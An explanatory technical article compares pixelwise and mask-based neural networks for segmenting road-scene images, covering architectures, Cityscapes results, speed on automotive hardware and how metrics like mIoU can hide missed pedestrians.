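# Pixelwise and region classification by neural networks, and how reliable they are for segmenting road scenes

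## What a segmentation network computes, and how that differs from classifying a whole image

Semantic segmentation assigns one class from a fixed list, such as road, pedestrian or car, to every pixel of an image. Given an image from a car's front camera, a segmentation network returns a second image of the same size, in which each pixel has a class instead of a colour. A whole-image classifier, the older kind of network, returns one label for the entire image. Segmentation networks grew out of classifiers and share most of their parts, but they can go wrong in more ways. A classifier's single label is either right or wrong, whereas a segmentation network can label nearly the whole street correctly and still miss one cyclist.

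The most direct use of such a label map in a car is to find free road surface. The pixels labelled road outline where the car might go, and the planning software can test a short path or an emergency manoeuvre against that outline. Kerbs, stop lines and crossings add further constraints if the list of classes includes them. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tie this use to local planning and collision avoidance, but they warn against equating road surface with drivable space, because a stretch of asphalt may be blocked, under construction or cut off by a traffic island. The label map also lacks the distances in metres that the planning software needs, and near the horizon a few rows of pixels cover a long stretch of road. Many newer systems therefore convert camera data into a top-down grid around the car, often with the help of laser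 range measurements. Segmenting the camera image is thus usually one stage among several, and later stages may correct its errors or pass them on.

### From one label to a map of labels

A colour image enters a network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights that is often 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the same local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own map of responses. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. A classic classifier ends in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. The last of these layers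 outputs one number per class, called the class score.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3 for bus, 1 for truck and 0 for car become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the classifier's answer is bus. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a bus and 2.17 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many images. Neither softmax nor this training guarantees that answers with a probability of 84 per cent are right 84 per cent of the time.

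Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to convert a whole-image classifier into a network that labels every pixel. A classifier's fully connected layers accept only one input size and "throw away spatial coordinates", but each is equivalent to a convolution whose filter covers the layer's whole input. With its layers rewritten as convolutions, the network accepts an image of any size and produces a grid of class scores for larger images. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, gives one set of scores for a 227 × 227 image, while its convolutional version gives a 10 × 10 grid for a 500 × 500 image. Computing the grid takes 22 milliseconds, and classifying one 227 × 227 window takes 1.2. The grid is therefore more than five times faster than a hundred separate runs, because neighbouring windows share most of their computation. Long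 and his co-authors kept the weights that the classifiers had learned from whole-image labels, added a new scoring layer, and continued training on images labelled at every pixel.

The classifiers that Long and colleagues converted lose resolution because they shrink the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so each cell of the final grid covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. This shrinking half of the network is the encoder, and the other half, the decoder, enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The simplest decoder interpolates, giving each pixel a blend of the scores of the four nearest cells, which blurs outlines. Long and colleagues sharpened the outlines with skip connections, which add class scores from earlier layers, where the grid is finer, to the enlarged coarse scores. Going from a 32-pixel grid to a 16-pixel one raised the mIoU (the standard measure of overlap between predicted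 and true regions, averaged over classes) from 59.4 to 62.4 per cent on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs. A further step to an 8-pixel grid raised it only to 62.7. That last version, FCN-8s, later became a common subject for experiments with attacks.

The training loss is the classifier's loss, summed over the image. In the notation of Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov (2021), in *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation*, it reads

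L = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where i runs over all pixels, yᵢ is the correct class of pixel i, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to that class there. This is pixelwise classification; its rival, mask classification, proposes whole regions and gives each region one class.

Two properties of the sum matter for safety. First, every pixel has the same weight, so a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels contributes 1,000 terms, while the road in the same image may contribute several hundred thousand. Second, no term compares a pixel with its neighbour, so a pedestrian whose legs are labelled as road counts as partly correct. Any coherence in the label map comes from the computation that the pixels share. On PASCAL VOC, where background fills about three quarters of the pixels, Long and his co-authors found no need to give rare classes extra weight. That may not hold for street scenes,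 where the most important objects can be very small.

### Cityscapes and the size of the output

Road-scene segmentation is usually tested on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Its core is 5,000 images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, each with a hand-drawn label map. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and the test labels are not public. No city appears in more than one of the three sets, so a network cannot score well by memorising streets.

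Annotating and checking each image took more than an hour and a half. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96 per cent of the pixels, or 98 per cent excluding pixels that either had marked as unclear. Some of the error counted near an outline is therefore disagreement about where the outline runs.

The annotators used 30 classes, of which the benchmark evaluates 19: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Someone pushing a bicycle is labelled as a person, someone riding it as a rider, and a driver visible through a windscreen as part of the car. Training and scoring both skip unclear pixels. A network with these 19 outputs has no label for anything else, so it will assign a mattress on the road to one of the 19 classes. The recordings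 run from spring to autumn, and Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow.

For an image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, the segmentation network assigns about 2.1 million labels, one per pixel. It computes 19 scores for each pixel, or about 40 million in total. A classifier for ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many of these networks are first trained, computes 1,000 scores and assigns one label to the whole image. At the Cityscapes camera's 17 frames per second, the segmentation network would assign about 36 million labels per second. Even if only one in a thousand were wrong, each frame would contain about 2,100 mislabeled pixels. These errors would hardly matter to a driver if they were scattered along the edges of buildings, but they could cover a pedestrian if they were clumped together.

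Clumps are quite likely, because the decisions are far from independent. On an image of this size, a network with a 32-pixel grid computes only 64 × 32, or 2,048, separate sets of scores and interpolates the rest. Cordts and his co-authors measured the effect of this coarseness alone. They took the correct label maps, reduced them by a given factor, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a network had produced it. The mIoU was 90.7 per cent at a factor of 8 and 75.4 at 32. When they weighted the pixels so that small pedestrians and vehicles counted as much as large ones, the scores fell to 82.8 and 53.7. A coarse output grid therefore reduces accuracy most for small road users, even when every cell has the right class.

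### Receptive field and context

A single grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or a van, so the network has to use the surrounding pixels to label it. The region of the image that can influence a given output is called that output's receptive field. One 3 × 3 convolution has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels. Adding a second widens it to 5 × 5, and a third to 7 × 7. Shrinking the feature map makes the receptive field grow faster than stacking layers alone, because each halving of the map's width and height doubles the number of image pixels that one step on the map spans. By combining stacking and shrinking, the most accurate network of Long and his co-authors reaches a receptive field of 404 × 404 pixels.

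The nominal receptive field overstates how much of the image substantially affects an output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how strongly an output responds to a slight change in each input pixel. Influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the output along many more paths through the layers than pixels at the edge do. For simplified networks, they proved that the curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows in proportion to that number, so the effective fraction of the field shrinks as layers are added. In a network for labelling street scenes, the nominal field measured 505 × 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it, and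 the larger figure is still only about 7 per cent of the nominal area. Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015), in *ParseNet*, found a similar gap when they slid a small patch of random noise over the image. The positions where the noise changed the last layer of a fully convolutional network covered barely a quarter of the picture.

Researchers have used three main techniques to widen the receptive field. *ParseNet* uses pooling to condense the features of the entire image into one global summary, which it combines with the local features at every position. Dilated convolution spreads the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter apart and skips the pixels in between. *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) doubles the spacing from layer to layer, so that three layers reach 3 × 3, then 7 × 7, then 15 × 15 positions, with no more weights than ordinary layers and no loss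 of resolution. Adding a module of such layers raised the network's mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 69.8 to 71.3 per cent, and a larger version of the module raised it to 72.1.

Attention removes the limit on receptive field. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation from a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers*, cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each layer computes a weight for every pair of patches and updates each patch with a weighted sum over all of them, so every output can draw on the whole image from the first layer onward. This computation grows with the square of the number of patches, and a full Cityscapes image would have 8,192 patches and 67 million pairs. On the Cityscapes validation images, one of these networks, with 98 million weights, reached an mIoU of 79.45 per cent, against 75.52 for a fully convolutional network with 69 million.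 The two networks differ in more than their receptive fields, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

Context is the part of the image outside a pixel or object that influences its label. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) tested how much a network relies on context by blanking out parts of the PASCAL VOC photographs, in the journal version of the paper on fully convolutional networks. All their scores here are mIoU over the object classes.

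| What the network received | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete images | 84.8 |
| Background blanked out at test time | 81.0 |
| Objects blanked out at test time | 19.8 |
| Objects blanked out in training and at test time | 37.8 |
| Only the silhouettes, in training and at test time | 29.1 |

Shelhamer and colleagues conclude that the network's decision depends mainly on the object's own pixels and less on context. The fourth row shows how much a network can infer from the surroundings alone, although part of that score must come from the silhouette, since a blanked-out object leaves a hole of its own shape. The test used an early convolutional network with a narrow effective receptive field, so it provides little evidence about networks with attention, which have a direct path from every patch to every other.

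Context can make a segmentation network more or less reliable. The network can use the surrounding street to label an ambiguous grey patch, but a disturbance in one part of the image can also change the labels in another. A whole-image classifier has no counterpart to this second effect because its single label is not tied to a particular location.

### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

Unlike the effects of fog or darkness, an adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone has computed to make the network wrong. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, write the altered image as x + ξ, where x is the original and ξ holds the change to each colour value of each pixel. The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any of these values, so |ξ| ≤ ε everywhere.

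If a pixel of asphalt has the colour values 110, 112 and 115, and the budget is 4 grey levels out of 255, red may lie anywhere from 106 to 114, green from 108 to 116 and blue from 111 to 119. The colour (114, 108, 115) is within the budget, but (116, 112, 115) exceeds it because red has changed by 6, even though green and blue are unchanged. Some papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 grey levels appears as 0.031.

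The budget limits how much each colour value can change, but all of the roughly 6.3 million values in a Cityscapes image can change at once. Metzen and colleagues mostly use a budget of 10, about 4 per cent of the range, which a person notices only on closer inspection. Random noise of that strength usually does little harm, because its positive and negative changes largely cancel in the sums that a convolution computes. A computed perturbation chooses the sign of each change to push those sums in the harmful direction. This kind of budget applies to changes to an image file; for a printed pattern in the street, the natural limit is its area.

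An attacker has only one label to change when the network classifies a whole image. With a segmentation network, the attacker can target any set of pixels and choose a false class for each, while trying to leave the rest of the map unchanged. The attacker cannot treat each pixel separately, because the receptive fields of neighbouring outputs overlap, and a change to the image that helps the attack at one pixel may hinder it at the next.

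## Choosing what to classify: single pixels or whole regions

A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels to label, but a street usually contains only a few dozen things worth naming. Pixelwise and region-based networks can produce the same label map, and their scores on Cityscapes are close, but their mistakes can look quite different.

### From boxes to masks

R-CNN (2013), short for region-based convolutional neural network, started with up to about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object. A separate algorithm produced them by repeatedly merging similar neighbouring patches of the image and drawing a box around each result. A convolutional network then processed each box separately, classified its contents as a type of object or as background, and corrected the box's position. Many boxes would cover the same car, so a final step kept the highest-scoring box and deleted those that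 overlapped it heavily.

Fast R-CNN (2015) avoided most of this work by running the network once over the whole image and cutting each box out of the resulting feature map. Faster R-CNN, from the same year, let the network propose the boxes as well. Mask R-CNN (2017) added an outline by predicting whether each cell of a small grid inside the box belongs to the object. It also samples the feature map at positions between cells instead of rounding to the nearest one, because a rounding error that hardly affects the class can visibly shift the outline.

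Boxes work well for cars but badly for roads. A box around the road also contains most of the traffic on it, and the pavements on either side of a street may have nearly the same box as the road between them. These problems matter less if the network only has to find countable objects, so the choice of method depends partly on the output the car needs.

### Semantic, instance and panoptic output

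Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, distinguish three kinds of output. Semantic segmentation gives one region per class, so five parked cars form a single car region. Instance segmentation gives each countable object its own region and ignores road, sky and other uncountable classes. Panoptic segmentation gives one region to each countable object and one to each uncountable class. Eight of the 19 Cityscapes classes, those for people and vehicles, are countable.

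If two pedestrians overlap in the image, semantic segmentation merges them into one blob, and software that predicts each person's path must then separate them. Region classifiers can return a different number of objects for each image, which a pixelwise network cannot do by itself because it has a fixed list of outputs per pixel.

The usual score for panoptic output is panoptic quality, or PQ. A predicted region matches a true one if both have the same class and their overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either region) exceeds one half. PQ is the product of two numbers:

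- segmentation quality, the average overlap of the matched regions
- recognition quality, the number of matches divided by the matches plus half of all unmatched regions, predicted or true

PQ counts small and large regions equally. If eight regions match with an average overlap of 0.8, two are missed and two are false, recognition quality is 8 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8 and PQ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Cheng and colleagues trained the same network twice on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, matching its predictions to the true regions by box in one run and by mask in the other. Matching by mask raised PQ from 43.7 to 46.5. PQ rose by 1.8 points for countable objects and by 4.5 points for uncountable classes.

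### How MaskFormer labels a pixel

That network was MaskFormer, which uses no boxes. It has a fixed number of queries, normally 100, each a list of learned numbers that serves as a slot for one possible region. Six attention layers update each query with information from the whole image and from the other queries. An encoder and a decoder compute 256 numbers for each position in the image, much as in a pixelwise network.

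Each query then produces two outputs. One is a probability distribution over the classes, including an extra "no object" class for queries that match no region in the image. The other is a list of 256 numbers. At each position, the network multiplies this list entry by entry with the position's own 256 numbers, adds up the products, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. These values form a soft mask, which shows how strongly each pixel belongs to the query's region. Masks may overlap, and their values at a pixel need not add up to 1.

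Training has to decide which query should answer for which true region, since the queries have no fixed meaning. For query i and true region j, with class cⱼ and true mask Mⱼ, MaskFormer computes the cost

−pᵢ(cⱼ) + L_mask(mᵢ, Mⱼ)

where pᵢ is the query's class distribution, mᵢ its soft mask, and L_mask a penalty for differences between two masks. The training procedure picks the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. It then adjusts each matched query towards its region's class and outline, and teaches the remaining queries to answer "no object". If an image contains 12 classes, semantic training pairs 12 queries and leaves 88 unmatched. The loss for each unmatched query has a weight of only 0.1, which keeps the many empty slots from dominating.

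The class part of this loss is again cross-entropy, but with one term per region instead of one per pixel, so classifying the only pedestrian in an image counts as much as classifying the road. Pedestrians benefit less in a crowd, because semantic training treats all pedestrians in an image as a single region. Cheng and colleagues show that with semantic training one query covers all the cars together, while panoptic training gives each car its own query.

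To label pixel x, MaskFormer chooses the class c with the largest sum

Σᵢ pᵢ(c) · mᵢ(x)

over all queries, leaving out "no object". Suppose that an image has only three pixels, two on the side of a lorry and one on the road below it, and that the network has two queries. Query A gives truck (the Cityscapes name for a lorry) a probability of 0.6, bus 0.3 and "no object" 0.1. Query B gives road 0.9 and "no object" 0.1. The table sets invented mask values beside the equally invented output of a pixelwise network.

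| | Pixel 1 (lorry) | Pixel 2 (lorry) | Pixel 3 (road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise probabilities: truck / bus / road | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 |
| **Pixelwise label** | truck | bus | road |
| Mask value of query A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mask value of query B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sums: truck / bus / road | 0.54 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.48 / 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.81 |
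| **Mask classification label** | truck | truck | road |

At pixel 1, the sum for truck is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The pixelwise network splits the lorry between two classes because it scores bus slightly higher than truck at pixel 2. In the mask classifier, truck scores twice as high as bus wherever query A is the only source of either class, so pixel 2 is also labelled truck.

### Where mask classification is more accurate

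Cheng and colleagues built two pixelwise baselines from MaskFormer's parts to test whether the formulation itself helps. The simple version scores the classes directly from the decoder's output. The matched version also has the attention layers and queries, so it differs from MaskFormer in little besides the formulation. All scores are mIoU in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Simple pixelwise | Matched pixelwise | MaskFormer |
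|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 150 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 37.1 |
| ADE20K-Full | 847 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 16.0 |

The gain is zero on Cityscapes and between 2 and 3 points on the other datasets. Relative to the matched network's score, that is a gain of 6 per cent on ADE20K and 15 per cent on ADE20K-Full. The main comparison in the MaskFormer paper lists a score of 17.4 for ADE20K-Full, but according to the appendix, that score came from a deeper encoder. With equal encoders, the score is 16.0.

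Two more experiments on ADE20K suggest that the gain comes from classifying whole regions. Training the matched pixelwise network with MaskFormer's mask losses did not improve it. MaskFormer still led by 1.8 points when it was given exactly one query per class, which removes the flexible pairing. Cheng and colleagues suspect that making one decision per region distinguishes similar classes better, which would explain why it helps little with the 19 fairly distinct street classes.

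A car maker might want more than 19 classes, and results on Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset with 65, give some indication of how the two approaches would then compare. MaskFormer reached 53.1 per cent there, against 47.7 for DeepLabV3+, a widely used pixelwise network with an encoder of the same depth. The two networks have different decoders, so this comparison is less controlled than those in the table.

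### Split lorries and lost lorries

MaskFormer and a matched pixelwise network have equal mIoU on Cityscapes but make different kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues also scored the same label maps region by region, treating each class in an image as one region, and MaskFormer's PQ was 63.1 against the pixelwise network's 60.2. They then split PQ into its two factors for MaskFormer and OCRNet, a pixelwise network with the same encoder. MaskFormer recognised more regions (recognition quality of 80.5 against 79.1) but drew them slightly less exactly (segmentation quality of 82.0 against 82.6). On ADE20K it scored higher than its pixelwise rival on both measures, so mask classification does not always produce weaker outlines.

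These are averages over regions, so they do not show what happened to any particular vehicle. The design allows the following failures, but the MaskFormer experiments did not measure how often they occur.

A pixelwise network can label parts of one lorry as truck, bus and train, because it gives each pixel its own class scores and a plain metal side could belong to any of them. This may be fairly harmless for collision avoidance, since all three classes are obstacles, and a later stage could check for such an odd mixture. It is more serious if the network labels part of the lorry as road or sky.

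A mask classifier can mislabel the whole lorry at once. If query A's probabilities for truck and bus are swapped in the example, both lorry pixels become bus. If query A instead assigns 0.9 to "no object", 0.08 to truck and 0.02 to bus, the sums for truck and road are 0.072 and 0.09 at pixel 1, and 0.064 and 0.18 at pixel 2. Both pixels become road, although query B's mask hardly covers them. Query A's mask still outlines the lorry as well as before, and the error comes from its class probabilities alone. After semantic training, the same query may cover every lorry in view, so one such error could mislabel them all.

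Panoptic output adds another way to lose an object. For COCO, MaskFormer discards any region that has a class probability below 0.8 or loses more than 20 per cent of its mask to other regions. This filter removes false objects, but it would also remove a lorry recognised with a probability of 0.75. Cheng and colleagues also tried a milder filter, with a threshold of 0.3, on semantic output for ADE20K. PQ rose from 33.4 to 34.2 while mIoU fell from 44.5 to 42.4, so the better setting depends on the metric.

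Both formulations can produce both kinds of failure. Pixelwise errors tend to clump and can cover a whole lorry, and two queries in a mask classifier may each produce a mask for only half of one. The formulations differ in which failure they are more prone to, and a safety test would have to count whole objects to measure that difference.

### Mask2Former and its successors

MaskFormer's queries attend to the entire image in every layer and take a long time to learn which regions to attend to. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mask2Former, which restricts each query's attention to the region it predicted in the previous layer, where the mask value is at least one half. Each query still receives context from the rest of the image indirectly, through the other queries and the shared image features. Without the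 attention restriction, mIoU on ADE20K fell from 47.2 to 45.5 per cent.

On the Cityscapes validation images, Mask2Former scored 83.3 per cent with a large transformer encoder, or 84.3 per cent when it averaged its predictions over several image sizes. SegFormer, a pixelwise network, scored 84.0 per cent with the same kind of averaging. Mask classification had caught up with good pixelwise networks on street scenes but had not clearly overtaken them.

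Cheng and colleagues write that their model, Mask2Former, "struggles with segmenting small objects". On COCO, with encoders of equal depth, it scored higher than Mask R-CNN on large objects (64.8 against 60.0 in average precision, the usual score for instance segmentation) but lower on small ones (23.4 against 23.8). In a street scene, small objects would include distant pedestrians.

Later work has simplified the design or enlarged the encoder. The Encoder-only Mask Transformer (EoMT) of Kerssies and colleagues has no separate decoder. It is a vision transformer, which applies attention to image patches, and its last four layers process the queries together with the patches. Training starts with Mask2Former's restricted attention and gradually phases it out, so the finished network does not need to compute intermediate masks. On Cityscapes, EoMT scored 84.2 per cent at 25 frames per second.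 Mask2Former, with an encoder of the same size and an additional convolutional module, scored 84.5 per cent at 7 frames per second.

This simplification depends on a large, extensively pretrained encoder. Kerssies and colleagues found that EoMT scored 1.1 PQ points lower than the more complex network on COCO when both started from DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The gap grew to 6.1 points when both started from ordinary ImageNet training.

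*DINOv3* (2025) presents the next encoder in that series. Its largest version has 7 billion weights, which stay frozen while a decoder based on Mask2Former, with 927 million weights, is trained for segmentation. The combination reached 86.1 per cent on Cityscapes, or 86.7 with several image sizes. The best earlier result in the comparison was slightly higher, at 86.3 and 87.0, but it required retraining the encoder for the task.

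A frozen encoder is useful in a car because segmentation, depth estimation and other tasks can share its output. EoMT does not work with a frozen encoder. When Cavagnero, Norouzi and colleagues (2026) froze its encoder in *PMT*, PQ on COCO fell to 6.8, compared with 56.4 for Mask2Former on the same frozen encoder. The frozen attention layers could not process queries because they had been trained without them. PMT therefore moves the queries into a small decoder after the encoder, and it matches the accuracy of other frozen-encoder networks at up to three times their speed. *VidEoMT* (2026) extends EoMT to video and removes the separate tracking stage that links objects across frames.

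Results on street images in *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) also favour EoMT. With a DINOv3 encoder, it beat both Mask2Former and a simple pixelwise layer on top of DINOv3. Mask2Former stayed below every EoMT run even after longer training. However, EoMT started from weights already trained for segmentation and the pixelwise layer did not, so the result does not settle whether classifying pixels or regions works better.

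*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed list of classes. The network takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. Its mask component comes from MaskFormer. A separate output estimates whether the named object is in the image, and the network multiplies each region's score by that estimate. If the estimate is wrongly close to zero, the network misses every object of the class, which is a more drastic error than the lost lorry. SAM 3 scored 65.2 per cent on Cityscapes, far below the scores of networks trained for its 19 classes. It could still be useful for labelling training data or for finding objects that a fixed list omits.

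### Which networks are fast enough for a car

At 50 km/h, a car moves 0.6 metres between frames at 25 frames per second and 2 metres at 7. The Cityscapes camera's rate of 17 frames per second is a reasonable minimum for a network that should process every frame. The table compares clean accuracy on Cityscapes with speed. BiSeNet's score is for the test images, and the speeds come from different graphics processors, so only large differences are meaningful.

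| Network | Formulation | mIoU (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | pixelwise | 68.4 | 105 frames/s, Titan XP |
| LMIINet | pixelwise | 72.0 | 100 frames/s, RTX 2080 Ti |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L encoder | mask | 83.3 | 14 frames/s, H100 |
| Mask2Former, ViT-L encoder with adapter | mask | 84.5 | 7 frames/s, H100 |
| EoMT, ViT-L encoder | mask | 84.2 | 25 frames/s, H100 |
| DINOv3 (7 billion weights) with Mask2Former decoder | mask | 86.1 | not reported |

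The figures for the two small networks come from *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet* (2025). The other networks ran on an H100, a data-centre processor that draws several hundred watts. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) uses a Jetson Xavier NX, which runs on 15 or 20 watts, as its example of automotive hardware. Speed drops sharply on such hardware. ERFNet, a compact pixelwise network that scores 72.5 per cent on Cityscapes, runs at 83 frames per second on a Titan X desktop card and at 7 on a Jetson TX1, an older embedded computer.

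Newer embedded computers are faster, at least on small images. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports 43 frames per second for DeepLabV3+ and 62 for the smallest SegFormer on a Jetson AGX Orin. The input images were 320 × 512 pixels, about a thirteenth the size of a Cityscapes image. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, these speeds would fall to roughly 3 and 5 frames per second on a full Cityscapes image. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) reports that networks with a better decoder ran at 4.5 to 16.5 frames per second on Cityscapes, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for the earlier in-car design.

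Small pixelwise networks on reduced images are therefore fast enough for a car today, but they score about 12 points lower in mIoU and lose detail in the distance. EoMT would keep up with the camera on an H100, but its speed there is a poor guide to its speed on a 20-watt computer. Shrinking its encoder from 316 million weights to about 24 million also lowered its PQ on COCO from 56.0 to 44.7, 5.8 points below the equivalent Mask2Former.

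## Counting errors: what average scores hide

An mIoU of 84 per cent on Cityscapes does not show how many pedestrians a network missed, because the score is calculated from pixels rather than individual people. The error rate of a whole-image classifier is the share of images it gets wrong, whereas the standard scores for a label map reduce several kinds of error to a count of pixels.

### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU

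Pixel accuracy is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of all pixels. IoU, short for intersection over union, measures one class at a time. For a class c, the true positives (TP) are the pixels that the network correctly labels as c. The false positives (FP) are those it wrongly labels as c, and the false negatives (FN) are pixels of class c that get some other label. Then

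IoU_c = TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c)

mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c IoU_c

where C is the number of classes, 19 on Cityscapes. PASCAL VOC ranked networks in 2007 by the accuracy for each class, TP / (TP + FN), which ignores false positives. A network could therefore improve its score for a class by painting that class too generously. The organisers switched to IoU a year later.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that benchmarks usually add up each class's TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before computing its IoU. An image with many pixels of a class therefore has more influence on that class's IoU than an image with few.

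Suppose that a distant pedestrian measures 20 by 50 pixels, or 0.05 per cent of a Cityscapes image. If the network labels the whole person as road, pixel accuracy for that image falls by 0.05 points. If the test set were this one image, with 10,000 person pixels and no other error, person IoU would fall from 1 to 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90. This would lower mIoU, the average over 19 classes, by about half a point. In a test set of 500 such images, missing this one pedestrian would lower mIoU by about 0.001 points, too little to show in a rounded score.

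Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, trained 15 networks and scored each in several ways. The table shows the results for one of them, DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes.

| How the errors are counted | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96.4 |
| mIoU, pooled over all images | 80.9 |
| IoU in each image, averaged over images and then over classes | 70.2 |
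| IoU for each object, averaged over objects and then over classes | 69.8 |
| IoU in each image, using only the worst 5 per cent of images for each class | 17.1 |

Pooling favours large objects. In one Cityscapes image, the side mirror of a nearby car covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as an entire car in another image. For trucks, DeepLabV3 reached a pooled IoU of 81.5 per cent and UNet 65.6, but when Wang and colleagues averaged over images, the two scored 53.9 and 53.0. UNet has a small receptive field and struggles with trucks close to the camera, which account for many of the truck pixels. But it handles small objects well enough to close most of the gap when every image counts equally.

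### How a label map goes wrong

The mildest failure is a shifted boundary. If a network draws the outline of a 400-by-200-pixel car three pixels too far in on every side, the car's IoU is still 0.96. The same error on a 20-by-50-pixel pedestrian gives an IoU of 0.62. Planning software can tolerate an error of a few pixels by keeping a safety margin around obstacles, provided the margin is wide enough for the obstacle's distance.

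Missing small objects is more dangerous. A classifier can correctly label a photograph "street" without detecting the cyclist at the far end. A segmentation network has to identify the cyclist's pixels, and when it fails, it usually gives them the label of whatever is behind the cyclist, so the label map looks like a plausible empty street.

A network can also label an object that isn't there. When a classifier does this, the false label replaces the correct one, but a segmentation network can add a false pedestrian to an otherwise correct map. In the example with 10,000 person pixels, a false pedestrian of 1,000 pixels lowers person IoU to 10,000 / 11,000 = 0.91, almost the same drop as missing a real one. However, a false pedestrian may cause needless braking, while a missed one may cause a collision. False objects also appear in the output of networks that take a text prompt. *Counterfactual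 Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) describes models that mask a plausible substitute, such as a bottle, when the object in the prompt is missing from the image.

A pixelwise network can give parts of one object different labels, which a classifier that assigns a single label cannot do. Lorries can be split this way, and people on two wheels are another typical case. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) shows a Cityscapes rider whose legs a network labelled as rider and whose upper body it labelled as person. Software that predicts motion might expect such a figure to move at walking pace. Early results on Cityscapes suggest that networks often confuse related classes. FCN-8s scored 65.3 per cent over the 19 classes, but 85.7 per cent when Cordts and colleagues merged them into broad categories such as vehicle and human.

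A segmentation network can confuse road with pavement (the class sidewalk), much as a classifier confuses two similar categories, but the segmentation error also has a location and a shape. Suppose a scene has 700,000 road pixels and 100,000 pavement pixels, and the network's only error is to label 30,000 of the pavement pixels as road. Road IoU is still 0.96, while pavement IoU drops to 0.70. Someone who checks only the road score would miss that the predicted road extends onto the pavement, where people walk.

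Classifiers and segmentation networks both neglect rare classes, but in segmentation a class can be rare in pixels even if it appears in many images. mIoU works well for detecting this neglect. A network that never outputs "train" loses hardly any pixel accuracy, but its mIoU can be at most 18/19, or 94.7 per cent. However, mIoU covers only the classes included in the benchmark. Cordts and colleagues left out the rarest of their 30 annotated classes, so no Cityscapes score measures how a network handles them.

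### Why neighbouring errors come together

Networks regularly fail on whole objects, so a count of wrong pixels is not a fair guide to safety. If errors were independent, a network with 96.4 per cent pixel accuracy would have a less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of mislabelling at least half of a 1,000-pixel pedestrian. But for the DeepLabV3+ network in the table above, the worst 5 per cent of objects in each class had an average IoU of 16 per cent.

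The errors clump because neighbouring pixels share nearly all the evidence for their labels. If two adjacent outputs each depend on a square of 150 by 150 pixels, the squares overlap by more than 99 per cent. A shadow that makes a coat look like asphalt at one pixel will probably do the same at the next. Interpolating from a coarse output grid strengthens the effect, and so does mask classification, which assigns a single class to each region. The pixels of an object may also depend on the same cue elsewhere in the scene, so if that cue is missing, they can all be mislabelled together.

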